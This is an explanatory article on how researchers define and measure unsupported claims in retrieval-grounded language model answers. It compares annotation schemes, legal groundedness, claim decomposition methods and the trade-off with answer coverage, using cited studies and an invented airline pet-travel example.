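# Unsupported claims in retrieval-grounded language model answers: definition, measurement and the trade-off with coverage

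## What a retrieval-grounded answer is and what can go wrong in it

A retrieval-grounded answer is one that a language model writes from passages a search system has fetched for the question. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. They store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights. These stay fixed after training, so the knowledge in them can become outdated, and nobody can look up in them where a statement came from. Fetching text when someone asks a question eases both problems, because the operator can replace an outdated document and the reader can go to the source. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Web search assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use it, as do help desks that answer from a company's own documents.

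Retrieval grounding reduces invented content but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes answers that still contain a figure, date or causal link that is not in the retrieved document, with nothing in the wording to distinguish it from the supported claims.

### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name and its two parts. The retriever worked on Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million chunks of at most 100 words. It turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the chunk's meaning, did the same with the question, and picked the five or ten chunks whose vectors matched the question's best. The generator, a language model with 400 million weights, then wrote an answer from the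 question and the chunks. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the fetched passages *z*. The retriever supplies *p*(*z* | *x*), the weight of each passage, and the generator supplies *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Nothing in the formula obliges the generator to take its words from *z*, because everything it learned in training is still at work. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength. On one standard question set, their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no fetched passage contained the right answer. A system that can only copy from passages would have scored zero.

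That design searches once and then writes. In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls the search. It issues a query, reads the results, rewrites the query and stops when it has enough (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat used search for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so one product may give a retrieval-grounded answer to a question that another answers from memory.

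Many products add citations. The model can write them along with the answer, or a separate step can look for supporting documents afterwards. A citation gives the reader somewhere to check, but the source may not support the claim, or may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated.

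### Claims and evidence

Checking an answer requires two decisions about what to compare. The first is which text to use as evidence. It may be everything the search returned, only the pages the answer cites, or a whole source document. This choice can change the verdict. Amani and colleagues traced a non-trivial share of claims to pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Those claims are supported when the evidence is everything retrieved, but not when it is only the cited pages.

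The other decision is what unit to assess. A claim is a statement in an answer that a checker can assess on its own, and one sentence may hold several. "Small dogs may travel in the cabin for €60" makes a claim about permission and a claim about price, and a passage may establish the permission without mentioning the price. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* works claim by claim so that a correction can change only the faulty part of a sentence. A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, unsupported if the evidence does not establish it, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it. How strictly to read "establishes" is disputed.

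### Where unsupported claims enter

Often the search has not found the information the question needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages held enough information for a definite answer. On Musique, a test set whose questions combine facts from several texts, the passages lacked enough information for 55.4% of the questions. A model should then decline to answer or ask for more information. The models of 2024 often answered anyway, and having passages made them decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without passages and 52% with them.

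Commercial products tested in August 2026 differed widely in how often they answered questions their documents could not answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products and asked 1,000 questions, 18 of which were unanswerable from those documents. Over three rounds, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 16.7% of the unanswerable questions, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's 98.1%. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and Google's product ran on one of Google's lighter models. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the two lower figures, but enough to show that Google's product answered far more often, despite an explicit instruction to decline that CustomGPT.ai's product had not received.

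Other errors occur even when the passages contain the answer. Mishra and colleagues note that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Models also misread passages. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a model asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The passage gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. They attribute the error to over-reliance on a correct but misleading source. On a strict reading, the passage doesn't say when Orwell wrote the book, so the claim is unsupported as well as false.

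To decide whether the search or the model caused an error, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) counts how many of the passages known to contain the answer reached the model. If more than half did, it attributes the error to the model. This rule is rough, because a passage that didn't reach the model may have been the one needed to answer correctly.

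A model also uses its own memory to fill gaps in the passages, and sometimes to answer even when the passages would have sufficed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that already has "Berlin" in memory may cite a document on Berlin's nightlife because the word occurs in it. It may also cite a document that does name the capital, without having drawn on it. The claim is then still supported, because support depends only on whether the text backs the claim, not on how the model arrived at it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. The danger is misplaced trust, because a reader who finds that a citation checks out will naturally assume that the model works from its documents, and may not check the next one.

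Overreaching inference is harder to spot because the passage is on topic. Joren and colleagues point out that if a text gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, it does not follow that Bob was born there. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) give a milder example in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where a passage says that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days and the model calls this period the best time to harvest.

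Claims that go further than their cited sources may be the most common fault in long reports. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles with citations, gets about 85% of its citations right, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Most of its errors are loose paraphrases and connections that are not in the sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven research systems for conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents support. Every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions to a degree the researchers considered material, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85–93% to that degree, depending on the question set. A model did the scoring, and it scored only each report's takeaways, where overstatement is most likely, so these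 rates do not apply to every sentence in a report.

### Support and truth

Whether the evidence supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose the only passage retrieved is this invented one: "George Orwell, born in 1913, published the novel *1984* in 1949." The publication year is right, but the birth year is a misprint for 1903. Four claims from an answer can then be classified by support and truth as follows.

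| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports it | *1984* came out in 1949. | Orwell was born in 1913. |
| The passage does not support it | Orwell's real name was Eric Blair. | Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. |

A checker who compares the answer with the passage will miss the wrong year of birth, but one who consults a reliable biography will catch it and accept the name Eric Blair.

Researchers usually call support "faithfulness" or "groundedness" and truth "factuality" or "correctness", while "hallucination" can mean a failure of either. To avoid this ambiguity, do Rosario and colleagues call missing support a "grounding violation" and a wrong answer a "factual hallucination". *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering inside companies, uses "correctness" more narrowly to mean that the response contains the expected answer. By that definition, a response can be incorrect without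 making a false or unsupported statement, for instance if it reports that evidence is missing when the question was answerable. A response can also contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) found that 91% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited.

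Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported claim is a fault. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it is not, and that a checker should look for false claims. Their data provide some evidence for this view. Four small models wrote long answers, mostly to general questions. About 90% of all claims were true, yet more than half of all claims lacked support from the passages, counting the few that the passages contradicted. For one model, Llama 3B, 91.0% of claims were true and 62.6% lacked support, so at least 85% of the unsupported claims must have been true. However, the prompt had asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so the share of unsupported claims is a result of that instruction.

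In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, the three products were right 97–98% of the time over all the questions they answered, but much less often on the unanswerable ones. They answered those 74 times in all and were right 45 times, or about three times in five. These questions were about obscure but public facts, whereas a model's memory may hold nothing useful about a company's internal rules.

So the chance that an unsupported claim is true varies widely with the subject, and a reader who has only the answer and its sources cannot judge that chance. Such a reader could not tell that the name Eric Blair is right and the year of writing is wrong. Someone who already knows the subject, or can look it up elsewhere, loses little from the extra claim and may learn something. Everyone else has to trust the model, which the retrieved passages were meant to make unnecessary.

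### Three quantities that share the name "coverage"

A system can avoid unsupported claims by writing less, so any measure of support needs to be paired with a measure of what the user did not get. Researchers tend to call this second measure "coverage", a term they use in at least three senses.

Answer rate is the share of questions that receive an answer, which Joren and colleagues call "coverage". Fact coverage is the share of the facts needed for a complete answer that the system states with support. The "completeness" score of Amani and colleagues, which they explain as coverage, is similar but does not require support. Claim retention is the share of an answer's original claims left after a filter removes the doubtful ones. It matters because deleting claims is safe but discards information, as *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* observes.

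Answer rate, fact coverage and claim retention count different things (questions, needed facts and claims already written, respectively), and one can change without the others. An assistant that answers every question with one well-supported sentence has a perfect answer rate but may have low fact coverage. A filter that deletes half of the claims in an answer halves claim retention, but fact coverage does not change if the deleted claims were all errors or repetitions.

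### An airline example

An invented case puts these distinctions side by side. A traveller asks an airline's assistant what is involved in flying abroad with a dog. A complete answer needs ten facts, and the retrieved passages, which serve as the evidence, contain eight:

- the weight limit for dogs in the cabin
- the maximum size of the carrier
- the place where the carrier must stay during the flight
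- the fee
- the deadline for booking
- the desk at which to check in
- the rule that heavier dogs travel in the hold
- the breeds that the hold excludes

The passages contain nothing on the other two facts, the rabies vaccination and the microchip that the destination country requires.

Answer A makes two claims, the weight limit and the fee, and the passages support both. Answer B makes eight claims. The passages support seven, and the eighth, that the dog needs a rabies vaccination, is correct but must have come from the model's memory. Answer C makes twelve claims. It gives all eight facts from the passages and adds the vaccination and the microchip, which are correct but unsupported. It also claims that the airline lends carriers at the gate and that a vet at the airport can issue missing papers, which are both false and unsupported. In all three answers, each supported claim states a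 different needed fact.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

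## What counts as an unsupported claim

Researchers disagree about when evidence "establishes" a claim. Some would call the claim about rabies vaccination in the airline example an error because the passages do not mention it, and others would accept it because it is true. Under one legal scheme, the verdict depends on whether the answer cites a page for the claim. Four definitions from 2020 to 2024 supplied much of the vocabulary for these disputes, and schemes from 2025 and 2026 have refined those definitions.

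### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that needs no technical training. Put "According to the source" in front of a sentence and ask whether the result is accurate. If it is, the sentence is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The formal definition has four conditions:

- The system supplies source passages along with the sentence.
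- The sentence is understandable in its context.
- Its meaning in context is a statement that stands on its own once the time of speaking is known.
- A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that the statement holds according to those passages.

The third condition is needed because answers often contain pronouns and fragments. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The statement to check is then "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." A passage that says he was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968 supports it.

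Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail an answer if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. In their guidelines, an answer that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" fails because the document gives only the year. Annotators judged each answer as a whole, so one such detail was enough to fail it. But they had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the answer addressed the question, so a false or irrelevant answer could pass.

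The definition's weak point is its reliance on a generic hearer, because real annotators differ in what they know and what they accept as supported. In one case, the passage listed awards won by "Veneman" and the answer credited them to Ann Veneman. Three of five annotators marked the answer as unsupported because the passage never gave her full name.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

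The AIS test gives a yes or no result and does not distinguish kinds of error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had already divided errors in machine-written summaries into two kinds. An "intrinsic" hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an "extrinsic" one adds material that is not there. Intrinsic errors include more than contradictions of the source. For example, one model's summary of an article on the London mayoral race called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the model combined terms from the article into a claim that the article does not confirm.

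*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar division to retrieval-grounded text. Annotators read nearly 18,000 responses by six models and marked each faulty span of words with one of four labels. The labels separate conflicts from "baseless" additions, and evident cases from subtle ones.

| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road. | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu. |
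| Subtle conflict | It is a hassle to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout. | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed on whether it contained an unsupported claim for 91.8% of responses, but on where the unsupported text was for only 78.8% of spans.

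Keeping conflicts and additions separate matters because a checking program can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. The program in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 75.8% of evident additions in RAGTruth and 82.9% of subtle ones, but only 15.8% of evident conflicts and 18.3% of subtle ones. In the question-answering data, conflicts made up about 7.5% of the faulty text, so this weakness would barely affect a pooled score. Some researchers still pool the labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains a span of any type, so conflicts and additions count the same, whether evident or subtle.

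In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) restated the categories in terms of logical implication and added one for claims that need outside knowledge. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models. Let *D* be the source document, *E* the relevant world knowledge, and *s* a summary sentence.

| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
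| Explicitly supported | *D* implies *s*, and everything *s* describes has an equivalent in *D* | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | *D* implies *s*, but only by inference | 13% |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | *D* and *E* together do not imply *s*, and *D* does not contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | *D* implies that *s* is false | about 3% |

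Most of the remaining sentences state no fact. Fewer than 1% are ambiguous, meaning that different readings fall into different classes. The scheme assumes that the document contains no factual errors, so it does not cover a misprint such as the wrong birth year for George Orwell.

### Groundedness in law

A court decision can be real and accurately reported but no longer good law, so a lawyer needs to know more than whether a claim matches the cited text. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) therefore judged legal research tools in two steps. They first sorted responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals, then compared the key statements in the correct answers with the authorities cited for them.

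Magesh and colleagues give the example of the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. They call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call a correct but ungrounded response incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

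Under Magesh and colleagues' scheme, an answer can fail even if it repeats its source faithfully. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered one question with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, citing a later decision that describes the standard and that no court has overturned. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong, and Magesh and colleagues count it as hallucinated. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, who had to ignore whether a source was correct, would pass it as long as the cited decision describes the standard as the answer does. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They call a response misgrounded if the model cites retrieved documents from the wrong jurisdiction, even though the response may be "grounded" in the computer-science sense.

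Vendors have used a much looser standard. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found the claim true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, even when the case was irrelevant.

The legal definition groups search errors and writing errors together, which suits lawyers because either kind harms them equally. It is less useful to engineers, who need to fix the search if the model accurately reported a bad document, but the model if it misread a good one.

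### Which text serves as the evidence

Even under a fixed definition, the verdict on a claim can depend on whether the checker reads only the cited pages, everything retrieved or the whole web. In the airline example, the claim about rabies vaccination is supported only if the checker may search the web. The false claim that the airline lends carriers at the gate is unsupported in all three cases.

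Researchers have checked claims against different evidence. Niu and colleagues used all the passages given to the model, three for each question. Rashkin and colleagues used the one passage that accompanied the answer, and their annotators failed answers that merely repeated an earlier turn of the conversation. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests responses to requests about a single document and counts both the document and the request as evidence, so if a user mentions that her sister lives in New York, the response may repeat it. Maynez and colleagues consulted Wikipedia and Google only in a second round, to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true.

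The evidence used to judge claims can also be narrower than the text the model received. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models 65 records from a phone and asked for forensic reports. They had decided beforehand that these records established no reportable facts, since a file or a timestamp does not by itself show who used a phone or why. The models still made 48 substantive claims, and the researchers judged 38 of them unsupported and one contradicted. A checker who accepted the raw records as evidence might have judged fewer claims unsupported.

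### Disputed cases

Eight kinds of sentence cause most of the difficulty. The samples below are invented and extend the airline example.

| Case | Evidence | Sentence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True but absent | Nothing on vaccination | "The dog needs a rabies vaccination." |
| Common knowledge | Dogs over 8 kg travel in the hold. | "An adult Great Dane travels in the hold." |
| Arithmetic | The fee is €60 each way. | "A return trip costs €120." |
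| Two passages | The hold excludes snub-nosed breeds. Pugs are snub-nosed. | "Pugs cannot travel in the hold." |
| Dropped qualifier | Many flights accept dogs. | "All flights accept dogs." |
| Hedged guess | Nothing on opening hours | "The desk probably opens two hours before departure." |
| Advice | Nothing on exercise | "Walk the dog before you check in." |
| Reported gap | Nothing on microchips | "The documents do not say whether the dog needs a microchip." |

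The legal scheme classifies statements by whether they are true and what they cite, so it appears below only where it gives a different result.

The vaccination sentence is true but absent from the source, so it is unsupported under Rashkin and colleagues' test. They failed an answer that dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945 because the passage named the musical but not the year. Niu and colleagues would mark the vaccination sentence as baseless, Das and colleagues would label it unsupported, and Jacovi and colleagues would fail the whole response. Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic but acceptable. Ding and colleagues would class it as out-dependent, which they count as neither faithful nor unfaithful. Magesh and colleagues would call it incomplete if it had no citation, and hallucinated if it cited a page that does not mention vaccination.

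**Common knowledge.** To accept the Great Dane sentence, a checker has to know roughly what a Great Dane weighs. Ding and colleagues describe an article that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six green jackets, which a model summarised as six wins at the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket could call the summary fully supported, so Ding and colleagues class it as out-dependent. Niu and colleagues' label for subtle additions covers "commonly observed norms", so they would probably apply it to the Great Dane sentence. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, but conceded that people inevitably draw on what they know. Jacovi and colleagues exempt claims that "do not require grounding", which could include the Great Dane claim.

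The choice has a large effect on the results. Ding and colleagues judged 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and put another 16% in their two "not sure" classes. Across the whole dataset, nearly all sentences in those two classes are out-dependent. A checker who failed every sentence that the document alone does not clearly establish would report 22% for GPT-5 instead of 6%.

**Arithmetic.** None of these definitions counts the €120 sentence as unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow arithmetic, Maynez and colleagues exempt anything a reader can infer from the document, and Ding and colleagues would call the sentence implicitly supported. Arithmetic is riskier when it relies on premises the source doesn't state. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of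 the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but a checker must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

The pug sentence, which combines two passages, is supported under the same three definitions if both passages count as evidence. If the answer cites only the rule about snub-nosed breeds and the checker reads only that page, the sentence is unsupported. A model can also add an unsupported claim when it joins facts. One source in RAGTruth reports that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman met the surviving members of the band at a premiere in 2006. A model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere, which annotators marked as an evident addition.

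If the source says "many" flights accept dogs and the answer says "all" do, the dropped qualifier is an error under all four sets of definitions, but they classify it differently. It fails Rashkin and colleagues' test because it changes a detail. It fits Maynez and colleagues' intrinsic category, because it misrepresents what the source contains, and probably Niu and colleagues' subtle conflicts. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions it is fabricated, unless outside knowledge shows that all flights do accept dogs. It is not contradicting, because "many" does not rule out "all".

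Das and colleagues have a separate label for it, "overstated or incomplete", and leave such claims out of the numerator of their hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = (unsupported + contradicted) / (supported + unsupported + contradicted + overstated)

This made little difference in their data because only four of 595 claims were overstated. It would matter a great deal for the research systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, which produced overstated conclusions far more often.

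**Hedged guess.** None of these definitions has a separate label for a guess that is marked as one. The sentence about the desk fails the "according to" test because the documents do not make the opening time probable. Niu and colleagues' labels for additions cover both hypothetical details and subjective assumptions. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, the sentence is fabricated unless outside knowledge confirms it. The word "probably" warns the reader, so a hedged guess is less likely to mislead than a flat assertion, but both count equally as unsupported claims.

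Rashkin and colleagues exclude commands and requests from their test, so advice such as "Walk the dog before you check in" is neither supported nor unsupported. Ding and colleagues would probably put it in their class for sentences without factual content. Niu and colleagues' annotators did mark some instructions as unsupported, including "Stir in cooked onions" and one that told pregnant women to schedule a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", where the source gave 24 to 30 weeks. Leaving advice out would miss errors like this, and advice is the part of an answer that people act on.

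A model that answers "The documents do not say" is making a claim about the evidence, and a checker can confirm it only by reading everything retrieved. Niu and colleagues told the models to reply this way when the passages lacked the answer. Magesh and colleagues count a refusal as incomplete rather than hallucinated. Jacovi and colleagues disqualify responses that do not adequately address the request, so a model gets no credit for reporting a gap when the document contains the answer.

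A related error is to treat missing information as a "no". In one RAGTruth task, models described restaurants from database records in which some fields were blank, and annotators marked it as an addition when a model reported a blank field as a "no". This rule produced 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in that task, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. With the rule, slightly more of GPT-4's descriptions than GPT-3.5's contained a fault (290 against 272). Excluding the spans marked under this rule leaves 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5.

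### Whether a harmless addition is a failure

The strict view is that any addition is a failure, even a true one. Niu and colleagues defend it by arguing that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and that operators usually tell models not to state facts without a reference. Jacovi and colleagues likewise bar all outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document. Maynez and colleagues reject the strict view, but their results lend it some support, since over 90% of the additions made by the models they tested were wrong.

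Maynez and colleagues argue that an addition is acceptable if it is true and improves the text. People who summarise an article draw on what they already know, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Human writers also do badly on strict tests. Annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, and in 73.1% of the best model's summaries. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, 54.1% of human-written news summaries passed, while a program that copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%. These results show that strict scores don't measure how good the writing is. Strictness may still be right for retrieval-grounded answers, because the journalists had not been asked to keep to the text of the article.

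The share of additions that are true varies too much to settle how they should be counted. Niu and colleagues tagged 846 of the 2,927 spans they marked in question answering (29%) as possibly true, whereas most of the unsupported claims by one of the models that Fadeeva and colleagues tested were true.

For retrieval-grounded answers the strict rule is the better default, because the reader has the passages to check against and often nothing else. But it works best when true additions have their own label, as they do in RAGTruth and in Ding and colleagues' scheme. Anyone who thinks these additions are harmless can then subtract the 846 spans and work with the remaining 2,081. Jacovi and colleagues' test does not allow this, because it gives the whole response a single pass or fail. The extra label takes more work. Ding and colleagues' annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page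 for every sentence they called out-dependent. Finer distinctions also leave more room for disagreement. Das and colleagues used five labels, and their first and second assessments differed on 118 of 612 claims.

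## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

These definitions apply to single statements, so checking an answer starts with splitting it into claims. Researchers call this step claim decomposition. A language model usually does it, following written instructions and a few worked examples. The number of claims is the denominator of the unsupported-claim rate, so splitting the same answer differently can change its score.

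### The unit of checking

Suppose the airline's assistant replies with one sentence: "Dogs under 8 kg may travel in the cabin for €50 each way, in a carrier under the seat, if owners book 48 hours ahead." The retrieved passages support everything except the price, which they give as €60. If contradicted claims count as unsupported, the unsupported rate depends on how the answer is divided for checking.

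| Unit | What the checker counts | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | One answer | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | One sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Claim with its conditions | Dogs under 8 kg may travel in the cabin if owners book 48 hours ahead; the price is €50 each way; the carrier goes under the seat | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Atomic claim | Dogs may travel in the cabin; the weight limit is 8 kg; the price is €50; the price is for one direction; the dog needs a carrier; the carrier goes under the seat; owners must book ahead; the deadline is 48 hours | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
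| Marked span | 25 words, of which "€50" is wrong | 1 of 25 (4%) |

If the answer had nine more sentences, all supported, the whole-answer rate would still be 100%, while the sentence rate would fall to 10%.

A single verdict on the whole answer tells readers whether they can rely on all of it, but doesn't distinguish one error from twenty. The verdict may also be harder to get right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that correct text around an isolated error tends to hide it. Marking the spans that contain errors shows an editor what to change, though RAGTruth's annotators agreed less often on where an error was than on whether there was one.

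Atomic claims, which carry one piece of information each, are a common compromise, but nobody has settled where the splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits into one claim per state, and these could be split further, down to "California exists". Each extra claim of this kind is obviously true and lowers the unsupported-claim rate.

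Splitting an answer into small claims can separate a fact from the conditions under which it holds. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a two-sentence text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. Two earlier methods, RefChecker and VeriScore, split this text differently. RefChecker produces four claims, one of which gives the population without a date. VeriScore produces two and keeps the population, date and exclusion in one claim, so a wrong year would make half of the claims unsupported. TriQua checks the population, date and exclusion together but counts them separately, so a wrong year would make one unit in four unsupported.

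On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 when each fact and its conditions counted as one claim. The human scores were shares of atomic facts, which gives small units an advantage in this comparison.

### From text to claims

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked the claims in machine-written biographies against a source such as Wikipedia. To extract the claims, it cut each biography into sentences and had a language model break each sentence into "independent facts". *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that this method does not generalize to other kinds of text. FActScore extracted every claim, whether or not it could be checked, and left pronouns unresolved, so a claim might begin "His notable film credits" without naming the actor. SAFE, a 2024 successor, rewrote vague references and then discarded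 claims that seemed irrelevant, but lost some checkable claims in the process. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, divides extraction into separate stages.

**Selection** takes a sentence, its context and the user's question. It returns the sentence unchanged, the sentence without its uncheckable parts, or a note that there is nothing to check. For example, it should remove "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars".

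What counts as checkable depends on the field. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, excludes predictions, opinions and recommendations. The same rule would remove much of what matters in a medical answer, so *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) rewrites commands such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" as statements. The paper compares its extractor with those of FActScore and VeriScore on 300 answers to patients' questions, which a model had expanded from doctors' replies. FActScore extracted 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore extracted no claims from 14.7% of the answers.

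In three answers the researchers checked by hand, the methods that extracted more claims had a smaller share of usable ones. Of FActScore's 75 claims, 14 were usable, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. However, VeriScore's 10 claims would have left most of the medical content unchecked.

**Decontextualisation** rewrites the selected sentence so that it makes sense on its own. A claim can look complete and still lack context it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a checker may find him opposing regulation of something else and reject the claim. To measure how often this matters, they added the missing context to claims from four extractors and repeated the web search and the check. Depending on the extractor and search engine, 11.5–13.5% of claims received a different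 verdict. The share is probably lower when the evidence is a fixed set of passages, because a vague claim can't then lead the search to the wrong evidence.

Some sentences are ambiguous. If an answer says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, it may mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the context does not show which reading is meant, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. This avoids penalizing an answer for a claim it may not make, but it also leaves vague sentences out of the count. By contrast, the extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, includes the instruction to "prefer recall over precision".

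**Splitting** divides the clarified sentence into separate claims, but it can lose a condition. For example, one medical answer said that the doctors might recommend a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare", which the answer had not asserted.

A splitter can also correct a mistake without anyone noticing. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes a biography with a wrong birth date. The splitter might replace it with the right date, so the score would not reflect the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* tries to prevent this by having the model copy claims word for word, but the copied claims keep their unresolved pronouns.

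The last step is to remove duplicate claims. Liu and colleagues split a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. Their method attached the club to each trophy, which produced four units for three pieces of information. Counting the club only once brought scores slightly closer to human scores.

### Testing the claims

A good set of claims is complete, meaning that it covers everything checkable in the answer, and correct, meaning that it adds nothing. Huang measures both with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Completeness is the probability that the claims together imply the original text *c*. Correctness is the share of the *n* claims that the original implies:

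correctness = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*c* implies claim *i*]

Huang's third measure, semantic entropy, groups overlapping claims and calculates −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*), where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in group *C*. It rises as the claims become more varied. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, scored 95.7% for completeness and 94.8% for correctness. Huang's own model, about a fortieth of the size, scored 93.7% and 99.0%, but Huang had trained it to maximise these measures. The small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy but a correctness of only 10.8%, so variety alone is of little value. The test texts were also easy to split, averaging about 1.5 claims each.

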